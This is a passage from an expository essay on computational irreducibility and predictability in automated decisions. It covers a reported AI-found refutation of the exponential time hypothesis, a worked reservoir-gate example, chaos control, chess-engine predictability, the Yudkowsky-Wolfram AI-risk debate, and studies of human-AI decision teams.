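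Some questions about a universal system are therefore still easy to answer. But we can infer little from the count of 240 about how many of the interesting questions are easy. Few people would ever need to know, for example, that Rule 110 never produces 01010. A coarse rule can also be no simpler than the original. If we divide Rule 90 into blocks of two cells and call a block black when exactly one of its cells is black, the blocks' colours follow Rule 90 again. To be useful, a coarse description has to have a shortcut of its own and answer the question someone is asking. Whether that answer is good enough for a decision depends on what the decision-maker wants.

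### A belief about missing shortcuts that may be false

When no one has proved that a process lacks a shortcut, people rely on many capable researchers having looked for one and failed. In October 2026, AI systems tested this kind of evidence unusually severely.

A 3-SAT puzzle has n switches, each on or off, and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of those named is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any of the 2ⁿ possible settings obeys every rule. Methods much faster than trying every setting have existed for years, but their running times still grow exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that this growth is unavoidable. Every method would need a time of at least about 2 to the power δn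 in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

This is close to a claim about irreducibility. A program that tries all 2ⁿ settings in order and counts those that obey the rules is a deterministic process. If the hypothesis is true, there is a limit to how much computation any shortcut to the program's final count could save.

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. Both presented algorithms that count the valid settings in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so no fixed δ satisfies the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and a computer check in the proof language Lean followed a day later. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın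 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on the same day, without human input.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle of three switches. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Five of the eight settings obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, we can't count the settings for each rule separately. The method introduces a number T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3, which makes the total count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule no longer involves switch 2, and the puzzle splits into two easy pieces whose counts, 3 and 1, multiply to 3. From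 that value and the slope there, −2, we can follow the line back to the original puzzle at T = 0 and get the true count, 5. The full algorithm does the same with longer curves and far more complicated splits. It never goes through the settings in order, so it is also a shortcut in the path sense.

Nobody will save time with these algorithms as they stand. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's sharper proof and found that, for puzzles with a bounded number of rules per switch, it guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could write such a puzzle down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites a remark in Anthropic's paper that its bound starts to beat trying every setting when the number of rules has thousands of digits. Both companies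 state in their papers that the algorithms are not meant to be run.

The checking was incomplete when these works appeared. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, Lean confirmed a bound slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Such a computer check is strong evidence that the formal proof is valid, but Stefan Szeider of TU Wien pointed out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. He expected the proof to survive. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organize an independent review, and wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. According to Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, Williams said that they had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would not be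 paid. While the review continued, Dias and Lima took the proofs at face value, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis. Other researchers already treated the matter as settled.

If the proofs hold, hundreds of papers over 27 years relied on a false belief. This should reduce confidence in claims that rest only on the absence of a known shortcut. Failed searches are weaker evidence for Rule 30 than for 3-SAT, and weaker still for any one company's software, because far fewer people have probably worked on them. Not all experts had shared the belief, however. Williams told AFP in an interview (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he had publicly doubted the hypothesis and now felt vindicated.

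There is still reason to think that many supposedly hard problems are hard. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. If true, it rules out any method whose running time has an exponent that grows like a power of the input length L below 1, such as L⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms do not come close to that. Most results that relied on the exponential time hypothesis can rely on the Satisfiability Hypothesis instead, with slightly weaker bounds. One example is the problem of deciding whether a network drawn without crossing lines has a round trip that visits each of its n points exactly once. The exponential time hypothesis implied that no method could have an exponent growing more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out exponents such as n⁰·⁴⁹.

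NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, citing WIRED, reports that Daniel Lokshtanov thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues make a good case that much of this work can stand with adjustments, although some finer distinctions are lost. They are less sure about the conjecture they now rely on, and list weaker ones to use if it also fails.

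The October claims also do not affect the time hierarchy theorem, because it has been proved. The result about Rule 110 depends on a conjecture about parallel computing, which the new algorithms do not refute. They also provide no way to predict Rule 30, a market or the weather.

### A procedure for one process

Suppose someone says that an automated system's environment is irreducible and that nobody can forecast it. The following steps test that statement.

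1. Write down the exact question. It should name the feature to predict, how far ahead, how accurately, and from which starting states.
2. Look for a coarse description that answers it. Quantities that never change are a good place to start, as are averages and patterns that cannot occur. Then check the description against recorded or simulated runs, including unusual ones.
3. If the search fails, find out whether anyone has proved that no shortcut exists, whether the claim depends on a conjecture, or whether people have merely looked and found nothing.

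We can try this on Rule 184, a simple model of traffic. Black cells are cars, and a car moves one cell forward whenever the cell ahead is empty. With 60 cars on a ring of 100 cells, we can work out how many cars will move at step one million without working out which cells they will occupy. The number of cars never changes, so there are always 40 gaps. Once the traffic has settled into a steady pattern, each gap lets one car move forward at every step, so 40 cars will move, wherever the cars started. Real drivers change lanes and brake for no reason, so a traffic engineer would have to test a similar formula against counts from the road.

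If the search finds no shortcut, a proof that none exists needs careful reading. The time hierarchy theorem and the results about Rule 110 concern the worst case, so the inputs a particular system receives may still be easy. A proof may also rule out only very large savings, when halving the computing time would be enough to produce the forecast before the event. If the claim depends on a conjecture, it matters which one. Any paper from before October 2026 that cites the exponential time hypothesis needs checking against the newer results.

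For most working systems, nobody will have proved or even conjectured that no shortcut exists. The only evidence will be failed attempts to forecast the system, and the strength of that evidence depends on who tried, for how long and with what tools. If two engineers spent a week on it in 2023, it would be worth having a current AI model try before anyone calls the process irreducible.

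## How to tell whether a decision depends on what cannot be predicted

Even when a process is unpredictable in detail, it can be clear what an automated system should do. Wolfram argues that no finite amount of automation covers everything (premise 2) and that people must therefore go beyond it (premise 3). These premises are relevant to a system only if its decisions depend on details that nobody can predict. Whether they do depends as much on the standard the system applies as on the process.

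### A reservoir gate

In an invented example, a computer controls the gate of a reservoir above a town, and heavy rain is coming. If the controller releases water now, it will flood farmland and cause 2 million in damage, but the town will be safe. If it holds the water and the reservoir overflows, the town will suffer 50 million in damage. If it holds the water and the reservoir doesn't overflow, nobody loses anything. The controller is meant to choose whichever option has the lower expected cost, taking the two damage figures as given.

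If the chance of overflow is p, holding has an expected cost of 50p million, while releasing costs 2 million whatever happens. The controller should therefore release whenever p exceeds 2/50, or 4%. This decision does not require predicting when the rain will peak or which streets would flood. If forecasters put the chance of overflow at 15%, releasing would still be right if their estimate were ten percentage points too high.

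Unpredictability still costs money. When the chance of an overflow is 10%, the controller releases water every time, at a cost of 2 million. With a perfect forecast, it would release water only in the one case in ten where an overflow was coming, at an average cost of 0.2 million. The lack of a perfect forecast therefore costs an average of 1.8 million, and the cost would be the same for a human operator who could not foresee the rain either.

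Under a different standard, the decision to open the same gate could depend on the unpredictable details. The rule "Release only if the reservoir would otherwise overflow" requires a correct yes or no every time, which no forecaster can supply. Similarly, finding the shortest possible route through hundreds of towns is very hard, but a delivery company can use fast approximate methods to find a route that is short enough.

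In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) makes a general argument of this kind. He argues that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must cover every case, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. Even the best scientific predictions don't meet those demands, so an irreducible process can still be predictable in the ordinary sense. He relies partly on the coarse-graining results for cellular automata. His argument doesn't guarantee that an irreducible process will be predictable, though. Some coarse questions may be as hard as the detailed ones, and forecasters can find out whether the overflow question is one of them only by checking their forecasts against what happens.

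### Where the probability comes from

Weather forecasters get probabilities by running many simulations. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physical model repeatedly with slightly different starting conditions and physical settings (*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, 2025). Each run is one member of an ensemble, and the probability of an event is the share of members in which it happens. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) applies this method to ECMWF's forecasts for the weeks ahead. Those forecasts had 51 members and came out twice a week until June 2023, when they changed to 101 members and daily release.

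For the reservoir, engineers would feed the rain from each of the 101 members into a river model and count how many produce an overflow. Four out of 101 is 3.96% and five is 4.95%, so the controller releases water when at least five members produce an overflow.

Such a small count is imprecise. If the true chance is 8% and the members are independent samples of what could happen, an ensemble of 101 will have four overflows or fewer about 9% of the time. The controller will then hold when it should release, which doubles the expected cost from 2 million to 4 million. Mistakes are more common when the true chance is closer to 4%, but they cost less. At 5%, holding by mistake adds only half a million to the expected cost.

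Larger ensembles reduce this error, and machine learning has greatly reduced the computing needed to run them. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* compares ECMWF's ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a model trained on historical weather data to generate plausible weather 24 hours ahead. It forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next starting point. Google DeepMind's GenCast works in a similar way. In a comparison published in *Nature* in December 2024, it scored better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, each a combination of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. ECMWF began running its own machine-learning ensemble alongside the physical one in July 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

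Better forecasting scores do not always lead to better decisions. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. It adds these squares for each forecast and averages the totals across forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters who each predict rain correctly on six of ten rainy days. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48. The one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 anyone could get by saying 50% every day.

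A forecast with a good average score can still lead the gate controller to the wrong decision. If an overflow is coming, raising its forecast probability from 30% to 50% improves the Brier score considerably, but the controller would have released water anyway. Raising it from 3% to 5% improves the score by only about a sixth as much, but triggers a release that saves the town. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* takes its evidence from tasks of this kind, in which the right action depends on the weather. A designer should therefore replay past forecasts through the gate's rule and add up the damage. The rule also needs the right share of ensemble members to predict an overflow, even when overflows are rare. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) examines this requirement for machine-learning models.

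The probability itself can be uncertain. *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model* describes an insurer that puts a house's chance of flood damage over five years at 10%, with 95% confidence that the figure is between 5% and 15%. If the insured houses are close together, the expected number of floods stays the same but the interval widens. A single decision based on expected cost depends only on the average probability. If the chance of overflow is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the controller should treat it as 5% and release. The spread matters when the controller could wait for a better forecast.

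### Control without a long forecast

The gate controller has to predict days ahead because it cannot take back water that has already reached the town. A controller that can make frequent corrections may need to predict only one step ahead, even if the system it controls is chaotic.

The chaotic map discussed earlier takes x to rx(1 − x), with r = 4. At x = 0.75 the next value is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so a value of exactly 0.75 would never change. But the slope of the map at that point is 4(1 − 2 × 0.75) = −2, so a small error doubles and changes sign at each step.

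Suppose a controller can measure x and adjust r at every step to keep x at 0.75. If the measured error is e, the next error will be about −2e without a correction. Raising r by a small amount d adds about 0.75 × 0.25 × d = 0.1875d to the next value. The two effects cancel when d = 2e/0.1875, or about 10.67e, so the controller sets r to 4 plus 10.67 times the measured error. At x = 0.76, the error is 0.01 and r becomes about 4.107, which makes the next value about 0.749 instead of 0.730.

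| Step | x with r fixed at 4 | x with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.749 |
| 2 | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.666 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.890 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.391 | 0.750 |

The controller can tolerate small measurement errors. If each measurement is wrong by at most 0.001, x stays within about 0.002 of the target, because each correction uses a new measurement and earlier errors don't build up. The rule stops working reliably when x is more than about 0.1 from the target, but the uncontrolled map comes within 0.05 in about one step out of fourteen, so the controller can wait until then to start. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method of this kind in 1990.

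The controller needs recent measurements. A small error grows about a thousandfold in ten steps, so a reading ten steps late would usually be useless. The controller also needs a way to adjust the system, which engineers have for a gate but not for the weather.

Pinball is a more familiar case. AI Impacts, a research group, says that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Nobody can predict the path beyond that, but a player only needs to see where the ball is as it approaches the flippers.

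Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, expects only gradual progress in AI because simulation is difficult. "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe," he says. Liron Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, replies that intelligence is the ability to hit small, valuable targets in an enormous range of possibilities. The controlled map partly supports Shapira, since it shows that a machine can reach a target in a chaotic system without simulating the system's future. But the machine's designers had already worked out the target and the correction, and doing that is harder for most real problems.

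### Predicting that a chess engine will win

Sometimes the unpredictable process is the machine itself. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The article *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Weaker players therefore can't predict all its moves, but they can be confident that it will beat them.

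The article separates the two predictions with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make every legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players. But when Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, its search has probably found something the observer missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably bad. The observer should therefore expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

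Chess ratings rely on the same kind of predictability. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to average about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as one and a draw as half. The formula uses only the two ratings, which come from earlier results, so it can estimate the score even if there is no shortcut for predicting the moves.

These predictions are good because the rules of chess are fixed, the engine chooses moves to reach a known goal, and many earlier games show how well it does so. Predictions based on less evidence are more likely to be wrong. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) during the Go program's match against Lee Sedol, then added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the piece. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, an observer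 may be able to predict even the moves, because they can already know the best ones.

Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed AI risk, irreducibility and probabilistic prediction in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity because it could develop goals that differ from human values. The chess point fits this argument well because people might predict that a capable enough machine will achieve its goal without being able to predict how.

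According to MLST's summary, Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. This reply is reasonable, because nobody can predict that a machine will achieve its goal without some reason to think it has one, but it does not depend on irreducibility. One listener commenting on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility, although Yudkowsky's argument did not seem to depend on it. The post makes a similar point, that people could ignore the details of how an AI works and ask whether they would like the outcomes it steers towards.

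In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram also said that he had long been used to computers that were smarter than he was, and that he regarded the universe as smarter too. People's experience of living with irreducible weather is a poor guide to a machine that selects its actions by their results, because a storm does not select its path by what will happen to a town.

As in the chess example, designers can sometimes justify handing a decision to an automated system without knowing which action it will take. To do so, they need evidence of its results in similar conditions and a standard for judging whether those results are good.

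### Events outside the model

So far, the forecasts have assigned some probability to every event that matters. Wolfram's argument from surprise is strongest when they leave one out. Suppose the engineers' model omits landslides into the reservoir and cracks in the dam. None of the 101 members will then include these events, and running ten thousand members would not help. A forecast of 1% covers only overflow from causes in the model, but the controller treats it as the chance of overflow from any cause.

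Designers can add an allowance for what their model leaves out. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance of overflow, but the designers think there is a one-in-ten chance that it is missing something important, in which case the chance of overflow is 40%. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, so the controller should release. If they had guessed 20% instead of 40%, the total would be 2.9% and the controller should hold. Records of past failures can help them estimate how often the model is wrong. But the 40% describes events that nobody has listed, so it is little more than a guess, and the controller's action in this example depends on it.

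An allowance also cannot add to the actions available to a controller. If the dam is cracking, the best response may be to evacuate the town, but a controller that can only release or hold water cannot order an evacuation.

This supports premise 2 well, but most of the support does not come from irreducibility. As Tabatabaei Ghomi says, every scientific model has a limited scope and relies on assumptions. That would be true even if every process in the world had a shortcut. For example, Rule 90 is easy to predict, but the prediction fails if someone changes a cell by hand. Rule 30 has no known shortcut, but the rule covers everything that happens as long as nobody interferes.

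Irreducibility matters more, and Wolfram's argument is strongest, when engineers know all the rules but cannot work out all their consequences. A water system with 50 valves, each open or closed, has about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements, and testing a million of them per second would take about 36 years. An untested arrangement might be dangerous. Engineers can sometimes prove that whole groups of arrangements are safe without testing each one. If no such shortcut exists for the feature they care about, they may not find the danger until it happens.

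### What machines can do about surprises

Premise 3 says that people must step in. Before that becomes necessary, designers can have the machine detect that something is new, fall back on a safe action, gather more data, or make a new plan. Each of these measures can help but may also fail.

To detect something new, the controller can compare the reservoir's actual level with the levels in the ensemble. If the forecasts are sound, the actual level should behave like one more member, so it will be higher than all 101 about once in every 102 forecasts. With daily forecasts, an alarm that goes off whenever this happens would give three or four false alarms a year. Designers can reduce that number by requiring the level to exceed the highest forecast by some margin, but the alarm will then miss more real problems. It will also miss anything that does not affect the measurements. A crack deep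 inside the dam may leave the water level unchanged for days, and a broken gauge may keep showing an ordinary level while the water rises.

After an alarm, the controller can fall back on an action that its designers consider safe. But they judged it safe in the situations they had thought of, and the alarm goes off when the current situation may not be one of them. For many machines the fallback is to stop, which is dangerous if a self-driving car stops for an unfamiliar object on a railway crossing. For the gate, the obvious fallback is to release water, which is expected to flood fields at worst but could flood the town if fallen trees have blocked the river below the dam.

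Gathering more data is often better than acting at once, and a machine can calculate when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the chance of overflow is currently 5%, and a new forecast in six hours will lower it to 1% in four cases out of five and raise it to 21% in the other. If the controller acts now, it releases water at a cost of 2 million. If it waits, it will hold the water if the chance falls to 1%, at an expected cost of 0.5 million, and release it if the chance rises to 21%, at a cost of 2 million. The average cost of waiting is 0.8 million, which saves 1.2 million as long as a release six hours from now would still protect the town. This calculation is much harder for an event outside the model, because nobody can say how likely each result of the new data is. There may also be no time to wait. In 1963, a landslide into the Vajont reservoir in Italy sent a wave over the dam that killed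 about 2,000 people within minutes.

With enough time and data, the machine can revise its model and look for a new plan. A general-purpose AI might suggest an evacuation even if no designer had listed it as an option. But a single unusual event may provide too little data to tell which revised model is right, and the machine may not have the authority or the means to carry out its plan. Its standard may not cover the new outcomes either. For example, an evacuation at night could cause fatal car accidents, and a standard based on damage to fields and buildings gives no way to weigh those deaths against the harm from the flood.

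When all these responses fail, the controller still acts, since leaving the gate as it is counts as an action. It could call an operator instead, but that would help only if the operator were likely to do better in the time left.

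## Whether a person can settle what a machine cannot

Premise 5 of Wolfram's argument is that the choice must come from outside the automated system. This is a reason to call a human operator only if the operator can do something that another machine in the same position could not. Wolfram's own theory suggests that unpredictable events do not call for a person.

### The symmetry objection

According to the Principle of Computational Equivalence, a brain computes at the same highest level as other complex systems. So if a machine cannot predict something because no shortcut exists, a person cannot predict it either. For example, if there is no shortcut for working out next week's water level from today's storm, a human operator does not have one. If this symmetry objection is right, irreducibility alone gives no reason to move a decision from a machine to a person.

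Irreducibility may even favour machines, because without a shortcut the only way to learn the outcome early is to run the steps faster. The first 1,000 steps of Rule 30 take about a million cell updates. A person updating one cell per second without sleep would need eleven and a half days, while a laptop would need less than a second. A person may know a shortcut that a particular machine lacks, or vice versa, but the other could learn it too.

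A defender of Wolfram could point out that people's choices are irreducible too, so nobody can work them out in advance. Seth Lloyd thinks his theorem about predicting decision-makers explains why people feel free, because even the person deciding generally can't know the decision before making it. But the theorem applies just as well to a chess program. Being hard to predict also doesn't make a choice good, since random choices are hard to predict too.

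The objection would fail if brains could do something that no computer can, or if the machines people actually build had a limit that brains do not have. Several writers have argued for one of these claims.

### Agency and sourcehood

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to derive agency from irreducibility but denies that AI systems have agency. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it keeps internal states that do not depend only on its current input, generates some of its actions from those states, and reads from and acts on its surroundings. Nothing in this definition excludes machines. A gate controller that stores last week's water levels, uses them in its decisions, reads a gauge and moves a gate meets all three conditions.

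Azadi then argues that an autonomous system able to pursue arbitrary goals could imitate any computer, using its internal states as the computer's states and its surroundings as the computer's memory. The halting problem would then apply to the system, so no algorithm could answer every question about what it will eventually do. This proof treats the agent as a computer, so it can hardly show that computers are not agents.

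Azadi excludes AI later, in a definition of "enhanced computational sourcehood", writing that AI systems, "regardless of their complexity, cannot possess genuine agency or autonomy". Azadi credits Johannes Jaeger with demonstrating that algorithms cannot generate true agency. None of Azadi's theorems leads to the exclusion, so Azadi assumes it. It also conflicts with the rest of the theory, because Azadi's own "minimal agent" is a computational system that moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, and it too would lack agency if following an algorithm ruled agency out.

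Some of Azadi's other definitions add biological conditions, such as harnessing energy from the environment to maintain one's own organisation. These might exclude present AI systems because they lack something like a metabolism, but a controller without a metabolism could still choose the better gate setting.

Krumm and Müller ask when a process is the true source of its behaviour. In their example, a cook named John makes an omelette with maple syrup because he remembers his late Canadian wife. The evening before, researchers scanned his brain and apartment and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which predicted the omelette. John might worry that his memories made no difference. Krumm and Müller reply that it depends on how the computer got its answer. If every successful prediction has to contain a step-by-step copy of the relevant thoughts, those thoughts are the source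 of the choice, and the safe contained another copy of John. They call this property computational sourcehood. Unlike irreducibility, it does not depend on speed, so John can be the source of his choice even if the computer finishes first.

They conjecture that most computations have this property, but they have neither proved it nor found a fully satisfactory way to state it. One difficulty is that a universal computer could encrypt nearly all of its intermediate work, so simple inspection would not reveal the copy inside. Even if they are right, computational sourcehood does not separate people from machines. The conjecture is about Turing machines in general and covers John only if he behaves like a typical one. A chess program could be the source of its moves in the same sense.

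In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) argues that a person is the source of an act only if nothing had already determined which option they would take. This condition excludes every deterministic machine, however hard it is to predict, but it also excludes a deterministic brain, which Wolfram believes people have. Clech contrasts this with Christian List's account of free will in AI, which requires intentions, alternatives and control over one's actions, but not unpredictability. Irreducibility therefore gives people no advantage over machines under either account.

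### Gödel's theorem and human insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books from 1989 onwards, argued that people can see truths that no machine can prove. For any machine that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, Gödel's method produces a statement that is true exactly when the machine never proves it. If the machine did prove the statement, it could also prove the opposite by checking its own proof, and would contradict itself. So the machine never proves the statement, which is therefore true. A person who follows this reasoning knows something the machine cannot prove. Because this holds for every such machine, Lucas and Penrose concluded that the human mind is not a machine.

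The standard reply is that the reasoning shows only that the statement is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To learn more than the machine, the person has to know that the machine is consistent. Nobody knows how to check this for a machine complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Mathematicians also sometimes contradict themselves. The dispute has little bearing on most decisions anyway, because someone who could recognise the truth of every Gödel statement would still not know whether a hillside was about to slide into the reservoir.

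### How much a language model can compute

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) describes a limit on current language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of d numbers. For N tokens of text, the model performs on the order of N²d arithmetic operations, whatever the text is about. When Sikka and Sikka gave a small Llama model various 17-token prompts, it performed about 109 billion operations every time.

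They argue that such a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more steps than this. Using the time hierarchy theorem, they conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. They add that a second model could not check the first one's work, because checking can be as hard as the task. For example, checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative means examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

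The theorem is too broad as stated. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²d only when n is larger than d, and d is typically in the thousands. For n = 10, a cubic task takes about 1,000 steps, far fewer than the 109 billion operations the model performs on a 17-token prompt. The argument is better for tasks whose difficulty grows exponentially, because they outgrow any fixed number of operations at fairly modest sizes.

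A more general problem is that the limit applies to each token separately. The model computes again for every token and can use what it has already written. It could multiply two 100 × 100 matrices by writing the 10,000 entries of the answer one at a time, and each entry needs only 100 multiplications. Sikka and Sikka doubt that models which write long intermediate reasoning escape the limit, because one step may still be too hard and the model may run out of tokens, but they call this an intuition that they plan to analyse later.

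Agents can also call tools. A model that could never write out 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons can write a short program and run it on an ordinary computer. For 20 cities, a standard method that stores the best partial routes needs roughly 400 million steps, which takes seconds. Sikka and Sikka rule out such methods in their example, and they accept that several models working together can do more than a single model can. Some tasks remain too hard for any available computer, but people can't do those either. At one route per second, a person would need about two billion years to compare all the routes through 20 cities. A person who used a computer would have no advantage over an agent that did the same.

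A proof that a model must fail on some inputs also does not show how often it will fail. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar point about impossibility proofs modelled on the halting problem, and says their practical implications need careful discussion.

### What a person may have that a machine lacks

People can still be better at particular decisions for more ordinary reasons, such as having information the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts when a man will go to the cinema, until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula that week. Similarly, suppose the gate controller estimates a 3% chance of overflow and holds the water, and then a farmer phones the operator to report fresh cracks in the slope above the reservoir. If the operator now puts the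 chance at 20%, the expected cost of holding rises to 10 million, and opening the gate for 2 million saves 8 million on average. The operator would have this advantage even if the weather were perfectly predictable, because it comes from the phone call.

People may also make different mistakes from the machine, which can help even when they make more of them. Suppose the machine is right in 90 decisions out of 100 and the operator in 80, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 72 cases, only the machine in 18, only the operator in 8, and neither in 2. Someone who always knew whom to believe would be right 98 times. But an operator who overrules the machine at every disagreement is right only 80 times, fewer than the machine alone. To improve on the machine, the operator has to overrule it more times when it is wrong than when it is right.

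Having a stake in the result is a different kind of advantage. An operator who lives below the dam has a strong reason to check an odd reading, and other people can hold that operator responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this accountability as a design requirement. Investigators must be able to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it, and overriding the machine should not harm that person's career. Without that protection, a stake can make decisions worse. Operators who expect to be blamed for flooding fields, but not for following the controller, will tend to follow it even when they suspect it is wrong.

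### Experiments with people, machines and both

The best-known evidence on combining people and AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. It expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much this depended on which of the two was better. Where people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

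Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better when people and AI divided the work, though the analysis cannot show that the division was the cause.

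The −0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outliers. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results probably also sets the standard slightly too high, because some winners will have been lucky. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies found that a person and a machine together usually do not outperform the better of the two working alone.

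In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider pairs whose final decision is always the shared answer when the person and the machine agree. They prove that such a pair outperforms both of its members exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the machine, and the machine is right in more than half of the cases where the person gives way. They tested this on seven sets of clinical decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided.

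| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven comparisons, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI. The largest gain was on X-rays, but it comes from seven orthopaedists and twelve images. Most of the studies used simulated AI advice, and none was designed as a controlled test of the theory.

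In Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice in all four studies where clinician and AI together did worse than the AI alone. With the knee scans, radiologists kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times. When the advice was wrong, they kept a correct answer 202 times and abandoned one only 21 times. This is a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues suggest, in which a strong AI may suppress the corrections people would otherwise make.

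Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) tried to avoid this by letting a program choose whose answer to use. They collected answers to 1,886 questions on reading, factual knowledge, reasoning and detecting deception from the model GPT-5-mini and from more than 420 people recruited online. On the questions used to test the combination, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two by their stated confidence gave 69.3%.

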